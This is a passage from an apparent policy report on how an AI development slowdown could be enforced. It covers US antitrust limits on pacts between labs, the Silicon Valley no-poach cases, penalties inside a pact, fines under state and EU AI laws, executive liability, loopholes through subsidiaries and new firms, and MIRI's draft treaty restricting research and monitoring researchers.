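Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), so companies can't defend them by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

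The choice of test usually decides the case. If an agreement is illegal, anyone it injures can sue for three times their losses. The government can also prosecute, and an executive can go to prison for up to 10 years.

Suppose three labs agree that, for a year, none will train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Their customers would get weaker models than they would if the labs competed, just as drivers would get less petrol if three oil companies agreed to refine less. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see such a pact as an output restriction. If the court decided that restricting output was the pact's only purpose, the firm thinks even a compelling safety justification would probably not save it.

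The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in 1978. A professional society had forbidden its engineers to bid against each other on price, claiming that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful, since only Congress could make an exception on that ground. Labs make a similar argument when they call competition between them a race to the bottom.

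The labs' best defence is probably the doctrine of ancillary restraints. Two companies that develop a drug together may promise not to work on a rival drug in the meantime, because the promise helps a legitimate joint project succeed. Courts judge such promises under the rule of reason. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the doctrine protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, and that such agreements increase output and promote competition.

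John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have weakened this defence by talking so much about slowing down. He says they could have announced joint work on safety protocols and let slower releases follow from it. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes a joint promise to slow down from joint investment in safety research, which lets each lab set its own timetable.

The second arrangement is safer legally, but it is hardly a slowdown, because a lab that sets its own timetable can speed up whenever a competitor pulls ahead. To justify a shared speed limit, the labs would have to show that their safety project couldn't work without one, which they might sometimes be able to do. If a joint test of a new training method took six months, for example, the result would be of little use to members that had already moved on to the next method.

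Labs can also break the law by agreeing to limit their safety measures. Several European carmakers cooperated on technology for cleaning exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the US antitrust division, thinks labs that agreed not to deploy safety measures could face a similar charge. A pact should therefore make its safety standard a minimum that any member may exceed.

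### What existing law covers and what a waiver would add

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended, protects some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who wins an antitrust suit against them can recover only actual losses, not three times that amount.

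A joint institute for safety research could qualify, but a pacing agreement probably couldn't, because the Act excludes promises that restrict members' other research. The exception is a promise reasonably needed to prevent misuse of the venture's confidential information or results. Holland & Knight therefore describes the Act's protection as partial.

Labs could also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the government reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this precedent doesn't necessarily settle whether labs may coordinate on the pace of development, output or release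 dates. Customers, competitors and state governments could still sue after a favourable review.

Labs also lack general federal guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the existing guidelines in December 2024. The next administration began consulting on new ones in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

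An exemption passed by Congress would give labs much more certainty. It could protect them from private suits as well as from the government, and let them enforce the pact against a member that broke it. In early October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

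Congress has considered a far narrower proposal, by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Its sponsors reportedly got it into the annual defence bill. It would help labs warn each other about a dangerous technique, but apparently wouldn't help them agree to stop using it.

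Altman and Amodei seem to disagree about whether labs need an antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not require an exemption. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support", and suggested government mediation or waivers.

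But the two men are mostly talking about different activities. As Altman implies, existing law allows a lab to pause by itself, admit evaluators or share test methods. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, agrees that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Amodei is right to be cautious about a joint cap on training compute. However, the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that labs should voluntarily set standards together while lawmakers work on regulation.

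Mediation is less useful than a waiver because it doesn't exempt the companies from the Sherman Act, though an official who sits in on their meetings may keep them from discussing prices and customers.

### The Silicon Valley no-poach agreements

In the 2000s Apple, Google and several other technology companies agreed not to approach each other's employees. Most of these agreements were between two companies, and executives enforced them personally. In 2007 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, complained to Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive and a member of Apple's board, that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer. Google fired the recruiter.

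Jobs also tried to get the phone maker Palm to stop hiring Apple's staff, and hinted at a patent dispute if it refused. Palm's chief executive replied that the proposal was probably illegal. Facebook declined a similar request from Google and kept recruiting there. In late 2010, under pressure from departures to Facebook, Google gave all its employees a raise of at least 10%. One company that refused to join and kept recruiting could thus undo much of what the agreements had achieved for employers.

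The Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar in September 2010 and settled with them the same day. It argued that their agreements to restrict recruiting were illegal in themselves because they went further than any joint project required. The companies paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, but had to stop making such agreements for five years. The settlement still allowed recruiting restrictions that were reasonably necessary to a legitimate collaboration.

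About 64,000 employees then sued for lost pay. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement as too low, and in 2015 approved one of $415 million with Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm had earlier settled for $20 million. The larger settlement came to about $6,500 per employee before legal fees. The total was small for the companies and probably a poor deterrent.

The law has since become stricter, at least formally. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines warning that no-poach agreements can be crimes, even if unwritten. But prosecutors have struggled to win such cases at trial. A jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive in 2022, and a federal judge acquitted a group of aerospace managers the following year.

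European authorities had more success. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food-delivery company Delivery Hero and its subsidiary Glovo a total of €329 million, with Delivery Hero's share about €223 million. The two companies had agreed not to poach each other's employees, exchanged confidential commercial information and divided up national markets. This was the Commission's first decision against a cartel in the labour market. The fine covered all three practices, so it doesn't show how large a fine for a no-poach agreement alone would be.

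Delivery Hero owned only a minority of Glovo at the time, and the Commission found that this stake made the collusion easier. Frontier labs have similar ties. For instance, Google owns part of Anthropic, while its subsidiary Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic for researchers. A hiring pact between the two labs would look particularly suspicious.

### Penalties a pact could impose

A pact with penalties needs someone to decide when a member has broken it. The other members are poor judges because each gains if a competitor has to stop work. The embedded evaluators could establish the facts and leave the verdict to independent arbitrators, but the evaluators would need more access and independence than they seem to have now. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual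 property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

Any penalty also depends on the pact being lawful. Courts generally won't enforce a promise to take part in an illegal restraint of trade, so a lab that broke the pact would first argue that the pact was illegal. An exemption from competition law is therefore more valuable to the labs that keep to the pact than to the one that breaks it.

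**Forfeited deposits.** Each member could place, say, $5 billion with a trustee, who would pay it out if the arbitrators found a breach. Nobody would then have to collect the money from an unwilling company, but a court might refuse to let the trustee release it. Judges in California and most other states ask whether an agreed sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, and they refuse to enforce one that merely punishes. Since 2015, English courts have used a more flexible test, which might suit a safety pact better. They ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the other party.

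The pact would have to say who gets the forfeited money. Giving it to the other labs would look more like compensation and be easier to defend in court, but those labs would profit from accusing a competitor. Giving it to a fund for safety research would be fairer but look more like a punishment. The deposit could earn interest, so a rich lab's shareholders would bear little cost while the lab complied. A flat $5 billion deposit could shut out small labs, as critics of a cartel would expect, so the pact should scale deposits to each member's spending on compute.

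**Agreed damages.** A member could instead promise to pay a fixed sum for each month of forbidden training. This ties up no money in advance, but the injured labs would have to bring a claim before arbitrators, and the defector could contest an award in court for years while it earned revenue from the new model. Courts are fairly tolerant of estimates when a loss is hard to measure, as it would be here. But in most American courts the estimate could include only the other labs' own losses, such as customers who switched to the defector, and not the danger to the public, which is the reason for the pact. If the claim succeeded, the defector's shareholders would pay. If it failed, or if the defector had already spent the money on chips, the labs that had slowed down would bear their own losses and the legal costs.

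**Loss of shared compute or research.** The labs could fund a joint cluster for safety experiments, pool their findings, and let the cluster's managers exclude any member the arbitrators found in breach. The managers could act within hours, without suing anyone. The excluded lab might argue that its competitors were illegally boycotting it. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative for office-supply shops, the Supreme Court said that expelling a member was automatically illegal only if the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed to compete effectively. The leading AI labs together might well meet that condition.

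Exclusion would also hurt small labs, which might depend on the shared cluster, more than frontier labs, which have their own. Cutting a reckless lab off from safety research would put the public at greater risk, so the pact should withdraw the lab's access to shared compute but keep sharing safety findings with it.

**A temporary hiring bar** is the only one of these penalties that deals with poaching directly. For perhaps a year, a lab that broke the pact would be unable to hire researchers from members that were still slowed. The bar would have to cover licence-and-hire deals, or the defector could use one to take a whole team. It should not stop careful labs from recruiting the defector's researchers. The arbitrators would have to decide whether the accused lab had broken the pact and whether the other labs had really slowed down.

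A court would be more likely to strike down this penalty than any of the others. It is a no-poach agreement, so the labs would have to show that it was necessary to a lawful pact. California's courts are wary of hiring bans even in ordinary business contracts. In 2007 an appeal court there refused to make a company pay an agreed fee for hiring a consultant's former employee, partly because the ban covered staff who had never worked on the contract. Researchers could also sue for lost pay, as the Silicon Valley employees did.

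Most of the harm would fall on those researchers, who had no part in the breach. The lab barred from hiring them might be the one that would pay them the most. The benefit would be modest by comparison, since the recruits' labour made the rival only about 9.5% faster in the earlier calculation. Labs would be unwise to risk the legality of the whole pact for that benefit unless Congress had expressly authorised the hiring bar.

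A milder clause would let the defecting lab hire researchers immediately but bar them from frontier training for several months. They could change jobs without losing pay. However, evaluators would have to monitor what each recruit worked on, and could hardly stop recruits from advising colleagues informally. A court might still object that competitors had agreed to limit what workers could do in their jobs.

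None of these penalties would apply to a company that had not signed the pact. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative, Amodei writes that regulation is the most effective way to pace US labs because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

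## Fines, lost licences and liability for firms that break a legal limit

If a law held every lab in a country to the same limit on development, a researcher who left one lab could not join a faster one in that country. Such a law would need a penalty large enough to matter to a rich company. The main laws in Europe and the United States punish frontier developers for failing to assess and report risks, while penalties for development itself have only been proposed.

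### Existing fines

The largest fines come from the European Union's AI Act. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model, a category that includes frontier models, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows these fines when a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds or misstates information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure that the Commission has requested. The Commission can also ask a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The Act does not fine a company for training a far stronger model if the company does the required safety work.

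California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies its fines to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company commits a violation if it doesn't publish or file a required document, misleads the public about its risks, fails to report a serious incident, or doesn't follow its own safety framework. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

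New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act punishes much the same failures as California's law but allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit, and that a developer that skips the audit can face the same fines. Illinois legislators generally chose the stricter version where the two earlier laws differed, according to DLA Piper (2026).

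| Law | Maximum fine | Start | Maximum for a lab with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 | $1.5 billion |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | January 2027 | $3 million per repeat violation |
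| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $3 million per repeat violation |

None of these laws punishes a company for building a more capable model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement only has to identify the company, its owners and its contacts. A company that doesn't file one risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

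The rule that a lab must follow its own safety framework could do more for a slowdown. If a lab's framework promised to stop training at some level of capability and the lab carried on, California could fine it. However, the lab writes the framework and may change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Within two months of the law taking effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The rule also gives labs a small reason not to promise a pause, because a lab that never made that promise can't be fined under the rule for continuing to train.

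Only the states can collect the New York and California fines, so a lab that has slowed down can't use them against a competitor, just as it can't enforce another lab's employment contracts. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it adds no federal penalty.

### Proposals to restrict development

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Reason (2025) reported that advanced developers would have to submit information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. According to the text on congress.wiki, anyone who broke the rules would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. That minimum is a thousand times New York's daily penalty.

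The bill prohibits only deployment, so a lab that gave the department everything it asked for could keep training stronger models and using them internally, including to build their successors. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed it as a proposal in February 2026.

Two later plans cover development as well. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in the U.S. Congress, would provide for federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI. Amodei's outline of November 2026 would let the government block training runs.

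*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is much stricter. It proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and a licensing system for other advanced ones, based largely on how much compute a developer uses. A national regulator could shut down a training run, permanently revoke a developer's licence, have its team dismissed and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it could dissolve the company and auction its assets.

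These penalties would stop the offending lab, but they would also release its researchers and chips. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, gave up its licences to audit public companies after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing the investigation into Enron. Within months, its partners and staff were moving to competitors, often as whole teams. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

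A dissolved AI lab would probably break up the same way, and some of its researchers might go to a country without the licensing system. The buyer of its chips might gain even more. In the earlier calculation, a rival that took over all of a paused lab's chips became 41% faster without hiring anyone. A regulator that closed a lab would therefore have to keep other frontier developers out of the chip auction and find the lab's researchers other work.

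Licensing also depends on a regulator that can refuse powerful companies. *A Narrow Path* calls for independent regulators. These would be hard to create in China, because agencies there answer to the Communist Party and local officials benefit when local companies succeed. During China's campaign against air pollution after 2013, officials in two provinces under-reported emissions to protect their industries until the central government sent its own inspectors.

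In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes combining limits on compute with heavier liability. In most negligence cases today, a victim has to show that the company was careless. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, so developers would have to pay for any harm these systems caused, however careful the developers had been. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible.

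Developers of weaker or narrower systems, or of systems with strong safety guarantees, would face the ordinary rules. Aguirre's scheme therefore gives a company a financial reason to build, for example, a specialised medical model instead of a general agent. But it is a weak penalty for evasion because it punishes harm rather than fast development. A lab could break a compute limit for years and owe no damages if nothing went wrong. If the harm was catastrophic, the damages could exceed everything the company owned.

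Some legislators want to reduce liability instead. In February 2026, State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that had published both would not have to compensate victims for critical harms caused by mere carelessness.

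### Personal liability for executives

The best-known American model for holding executives responsible for their company's conduct is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or up to 20 years and $5 million if she does so wilfully.

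An AI law could require the chief executive to certify every quarter that the company has done no training above the legal limit and plans none. Compute would be easier to certify than capability, because the company can count the chips it used and the hours they ran. The law would have to cover private companies, most of which Sarbanes-Oxley leaves out. Scher suggests a similar measure for verifying a treaty, in which perhaps five or more employees from different divisions would regularly state that no restricted research is under way or planned.

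A personal penalty changes an executive's incentives. If she owns 1% of a lab worth $500 billion, and breaking the limit would raise its value by 10%, her shares would gain $500 million. A $3 billion fine on the company would reduce their value by only $30 million, but she would have to serve any prison sentence herself.

Certification also gives executives a reason to learn about decisions they might otherwise avoid knowing about. A chief executive can approve a research budget without asking how large each run will be. If she has to sign a statement about the runs, she will probably ask, and demand written answers from her managers. She also remains liable after changing jobs, so prosecutors could still charge her for breaking the limit if she left to found a new lab.

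The hard part of prosecuting a chief executive is proving what she knew. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. Five of the company's former finance chiefs testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. In an AI case, the best witnesses would often be the engineers who ran the training. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, so training engineers would mostly have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

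Criminal penalties can also discourage investment before anyone goes to court. Scher expects investors to put less money into restricted research if it exposes them to legal and financial risk. That would make it harder for a researcher to leave a slowed lab and start a company, since she can't train a frontier model without their money.

### Subsidiaries, new companies and contractors

A lab that wanted to evade a limit could move the forbidden work to another company, most simply a subsidiary with little revenue of its own. This wouldn't reduce a European fine. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains that the AI Act bases fines on the whole group's worldwide turnover. California also counts the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control) when deciding whether a developer is large enough to fine.

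Basing a fine on a parent company's revenue doesn't necessarily make the parent pay it. In a 1998 pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that owning a subsidiary doesn't by itself make a parent liable for what the subsidiary does. The government has to show that the parent ran the polluting plant itself or abused the separation between the two companies. A law limiting AI development should therefore state that the parent owes the fine, or the group could put the training run in a company with almost no assets.

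New companies are a bigger gap, particularly those founded by researchers from a slowed lab. The fines in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Suppose 40 researchers resign, raise $5 billion from investors and immediately train a larger model than their old employer has ever built. Their company would have no revenue, so none of the three states could fine it for ignoring the duties of a large developer. Europe could fine it up to €15 million if it offered the model there.

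If a company closes or sells its business to escape a penalty, a government can try to collect from whoever carries on the business, which is called successor liability. American courts usually don't make a company that buys another's assets pay the seller's debts. They make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the sale was really a merger, the buyer merely continues the seller's company, or the sale defrauded creditors.

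None of these exceptions fits a team that resigns, takes no assets and finds new investors. Labour law offers a closer precedent. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that a company that took over a closed textile plant and hired mostly its former workers had to bargain with their union. An AI law could likewise extend a licence ban to any new company that took most of its technical staff from the banned one. But that would punish researchers who left because they objected to the violation, so the law would need an exception for them.

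A licensing authority can refuse a licence in such cases without finding that the new company owes the old one's debts. The GLA (2013), which licensed suppliers of farm labour in Britain, announced that it had been right to refuse one to a "phoenix" company, which carries on a closed company's business under a new name. New York's disclosure rules could help a regulator spot an AI developer doing the same. They require a private developer to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who held such a stake in it or its predecessors in the past five years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar list. Neither requires a developer to disclose where its researchers used to work.

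A lab could also pay a contractor to train the model. California's definition of a developer partly prevents this because it includes anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which arguably covers a lab that orders a training run. A lab could instead train several smaller models, each below the compute threshold, and combine them. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning toward a model's total, but it is unclear whether the compute for separately trained models would be added together.

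A lab might stay in the United States while its contractor or subsidiary is abroad. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly extends it. Congress has done so before, for example in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which punishes American companies that bribe foreign officials anywhere in the world. A limit on training could apply to American companies abroad in the same way, but it would have to name their foreign subsidiaries and contractors explicitly.

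A government can restrict a developer's sales even when it can't reach the developer itself. According to the European Commission, the EU's rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. American states have some of the same power. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few commercial labs could afford to lose sales in all three.

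Control over market access gives governments much less power over a lab that isn't selling its best model. A company could keep that model for its own research, and a state-funded project may not need foreign customers. In those cases, a limit on development would have to rely on inspections of training runs.

### The advantage to large firms

Sacks objected to Amodei's plan on the grounds that large companies can absorb costs that start-ups can't, and the same objection applies to heavy penalties. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the Daily Herald reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. Critics can cite this support as evidence of a plot against start-ups, but it is weak evidence because those laws cost a large lab little and exempt most small ones.

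The objection is stronger against a flat fine. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. The same fine would bankrupt a start-up with $100 million in the bank in 100 days. A percentage of turnover treats the two more equally, but it takes almost nothing from a company that has investors and no sales. A law could avoid both problems by basing the fine on what the developer spent on the forbidden training run.

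The usual solution is to exempt small companies, as the three states do. In a slowdown, however, a team could leave a slowed lab and use that exemption to avoid the limits. California's legislature acknowledged part of the problem in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Different duties should have different thresholds. Audits and regular reports cost money whatever a company builds, so it makes sense to exempt companies with little revenue from them. A limit on training should apply to everyone, whatever their revenue. A training run of 10^26 operations probably costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so a company that can pay for one can also afford to find out what the rule is.

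Strict liability can even favour small firms. A start-up with $50 million would lose no more from a $10 billion judgment than from a $50 million one, because either would bankrupt it. A rich lab would have to pay either in full. Researchers who wanted to take greater risks would therefore have a reason to do so in a small, separate company. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by requiring every frontier developer to carry insurance, but the premiums would again burden start-ups most.

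## Treaty proposals that would penalise researchers

The fines and licence bans in a national law fall mostly on companies, and a researcher can escape them by moving abroad. A treaty could make the research itself an offence in every member country, so that individual researchers could be penalised. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

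Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". To show why limits on hardware aren't enough, they cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too few to be monitored.

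### What the draft forbids

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers training methods that would significantly improve general-purpose models or greatly reduce the compute they need, and methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites. It also covers improvements to AI chips and how they are made. Research for a particular use, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

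Under the draft, an international technical body would divide restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Controlled research could continue if the government monitored it and let the body review it. Every member country would have to prevent prohibited research.

Members would also have to avoid helping with banned research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying chips for it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. All three governments would be responsible for stopping the work. A government that let one of its companies poach a researcher for a banned project would therefore break the agreement, even if the project was abroad.

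### Penalties and monitoring

Article IX requires each member to have a domestic agency enforce the ban. The agency would keep in touch with researchers whose work came close to what the ban restricts and explain to them what it covers. It would also receive reports from people who accidentally made a restricted discovery. Its penalties would have to be "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and strong enough to deter violations.

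The draft doesn't specify prison terms. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes unauthorised disclosures punishable by fines and imprisonment. In his later paper on verification, Scher considers prison sentences plausible and guesses that criminalisation would end most frontier research.

Since each country would write its own penalties, a researcher could look for the most lenient country. The draft addresses this by putting pressure on governments. Any member could complain about another, which would have five days to explain itself. If the coalition's governing council found a violation, it could call for sanctions or make the offending country give up AI hardware.

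The draft would also allow monitoring of people before anyone suspects them of an offence. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to do restricted work or now do similar work, with the researcher's own government watching for misconduct. The coalition could track these researchers' employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI labs.

Scher and colleagues think monitoring researchers is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 people credited on models from six developers, then rounded up to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. They also cite a much smaller figure from David Luan, who said in a 2025 interview that he would trust "sub-150" people with an enormous amount of compute. But people in "adjacent" fields would need monitoring too, and about 70,000 people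 attend the top AI conferences.

An earlier version of the treaty accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article VIII of that version restricts more research than the later draft does, and Article IX allows closer monitoring of researchers.

| Provision | Book's version | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements to general models | Restricts any gain in a frontier model's capability or efficiency | Restricts significant gains in capability and dramatic savings in compute |
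| AI approaches other than machine learning | Restricts all of them | Restricts those that would materially advance towards superintelligence |
| Research for particular uses | No stated exemption | Permits and encourages it |
| Interviews and auditors | Supplied by an international agency | Supplied by the United States and China |
| Tracking of researchers | "Employment status and whereabouts" | Employment status |
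| Crimes against humanity | Suggests extending them to some researchers | Suggests the same |

Dropping "whereabouts" matters to researchers because a government can learn where they work from tax records, but it needs their travel records or phone data to know where they are.

Both versions suggest in a footnote that members could extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately pursues superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". Such a charge would be hard to prosecute. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty defines these crimes, and neither the United States nor China has joined the court. Most researchers who continued their work would also claim they expected humanity to benefit, and a prosecutor would have to prove otherwise.

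### Informants, interviews and auditors

Article X would protect anyone who gives credible information about a violation in good faith, including contractors, suppliers and relatives who help. Members could not dismiss, prosecute or deport them in retaliation, and a non-disclosure agreement would have no force against such a report. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and arrange their safe passage.

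That kind of asylum has precedents. A 1949 US law lets the government admit up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families, for intelligence purposes, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that refugee law may need amending, because it protects people who fear persecution, and those who inform on a secret AI project may not qualify.

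Informants are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each member of a covert team had a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others, a team of 40 would have about a 55% chance of exposure within a year, and a team of five about 10%. Whistleblowing should therefore work well against a whole lab operating in secret, but poorly against a few researchers exploring a new approach on ordinary hardware.

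Scher and colleagues list 28 ways to verify a research ban and rate whistleblowing and intelligence gathering as probably the best for finding covert projects. They suggest rewarding informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, an engineer whose report led to a $1 billion fine would receive at least $100 million, which is more than most researchers' unvested shares are worth. A secret government project pays no fines, however, so the coalition would need a separate fund to reward people who exposed one. Scher and colleagues warn that such rewards could look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

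Interviews would check whether a researcher had done restricted work since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the plants they visit. Scher also considers lie detectors and sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for an illegal project. Scientists haven't established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. Stings might deter poaching more than interviews would, because a researcher couldn't be sure that a lucrative offer from abroad was genuine.

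Organisations that once did frontier work would face closer supervision, including embedded auditors. These are modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also suggests monitoring software on work computers, and secure offices where researchers couldn't bring their own devices. Regular statements from several employees that no restricted research is under way would be cheap, but he expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

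Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use some of these mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He thinks whistleblowing carries little of this risk. The risk is greater with interviews and monitoring software, because a government that already persecutes scientists could question or watch a critic and cite the treaty as its reason.

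### Researchers who move to non-party states

A country that hasn't joined the treaty has no duty under it to punish researchers. MIRI argues in a forum post that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful moving to such a country would help it disproportionately. Fear of losing researchers could discourage other countries from joining, and a member could secretly move its forbidden work to a country outside the treaty.

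MIRI's main answer to relocation is to forbid treaty members' citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere in the world, so a researcher who moved to a non-party state would still risk arrest.

The new host country would be unlikely to extradite the researcher, since extradition treaties generally cover only acts that both countries treat as crimes. She would instead face exile, unable to safely go home, attend a conference in a member country or change planes in one. She would be largely confined to her new country if nearly every other country had joined, but could live comfortably if half the world had stayed out. The penalty would therefore be weakest while the coalition was small and most vulnerable to talent flight.

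MIRI would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to "rogue states", as the US government already does for employees of some important research offices. That is much milder than a travel ban, which could conflict with the right to leave one's country.

The coalition would make a defector less useful by denying AI chips to non-party states, though it couldn't stop all research. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, twice the capacity needed for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study. But Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to complete a run of 10^24 operations, so defectors could do little testing at scale.

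MIRI proposes that the coalition pay former AI developers to do safer research. This would give them a reason to stay, and a rogue state would have to offer more to recruit them.

### The International Science and Technology Center

Western governments tried something similar after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia's state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in the 1990s that mid-level researchers in Russia were often said to earn $100 a month. Many people feared that weapons scientists would move to countries such as Iran or North Korea.

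Germany took an early interest in the problem and helped bring in the European Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*. In November 1992 the EU, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* records that the agreement took effect only provisionally, in March 1994, because the Russian parliament hadn't ratified it.

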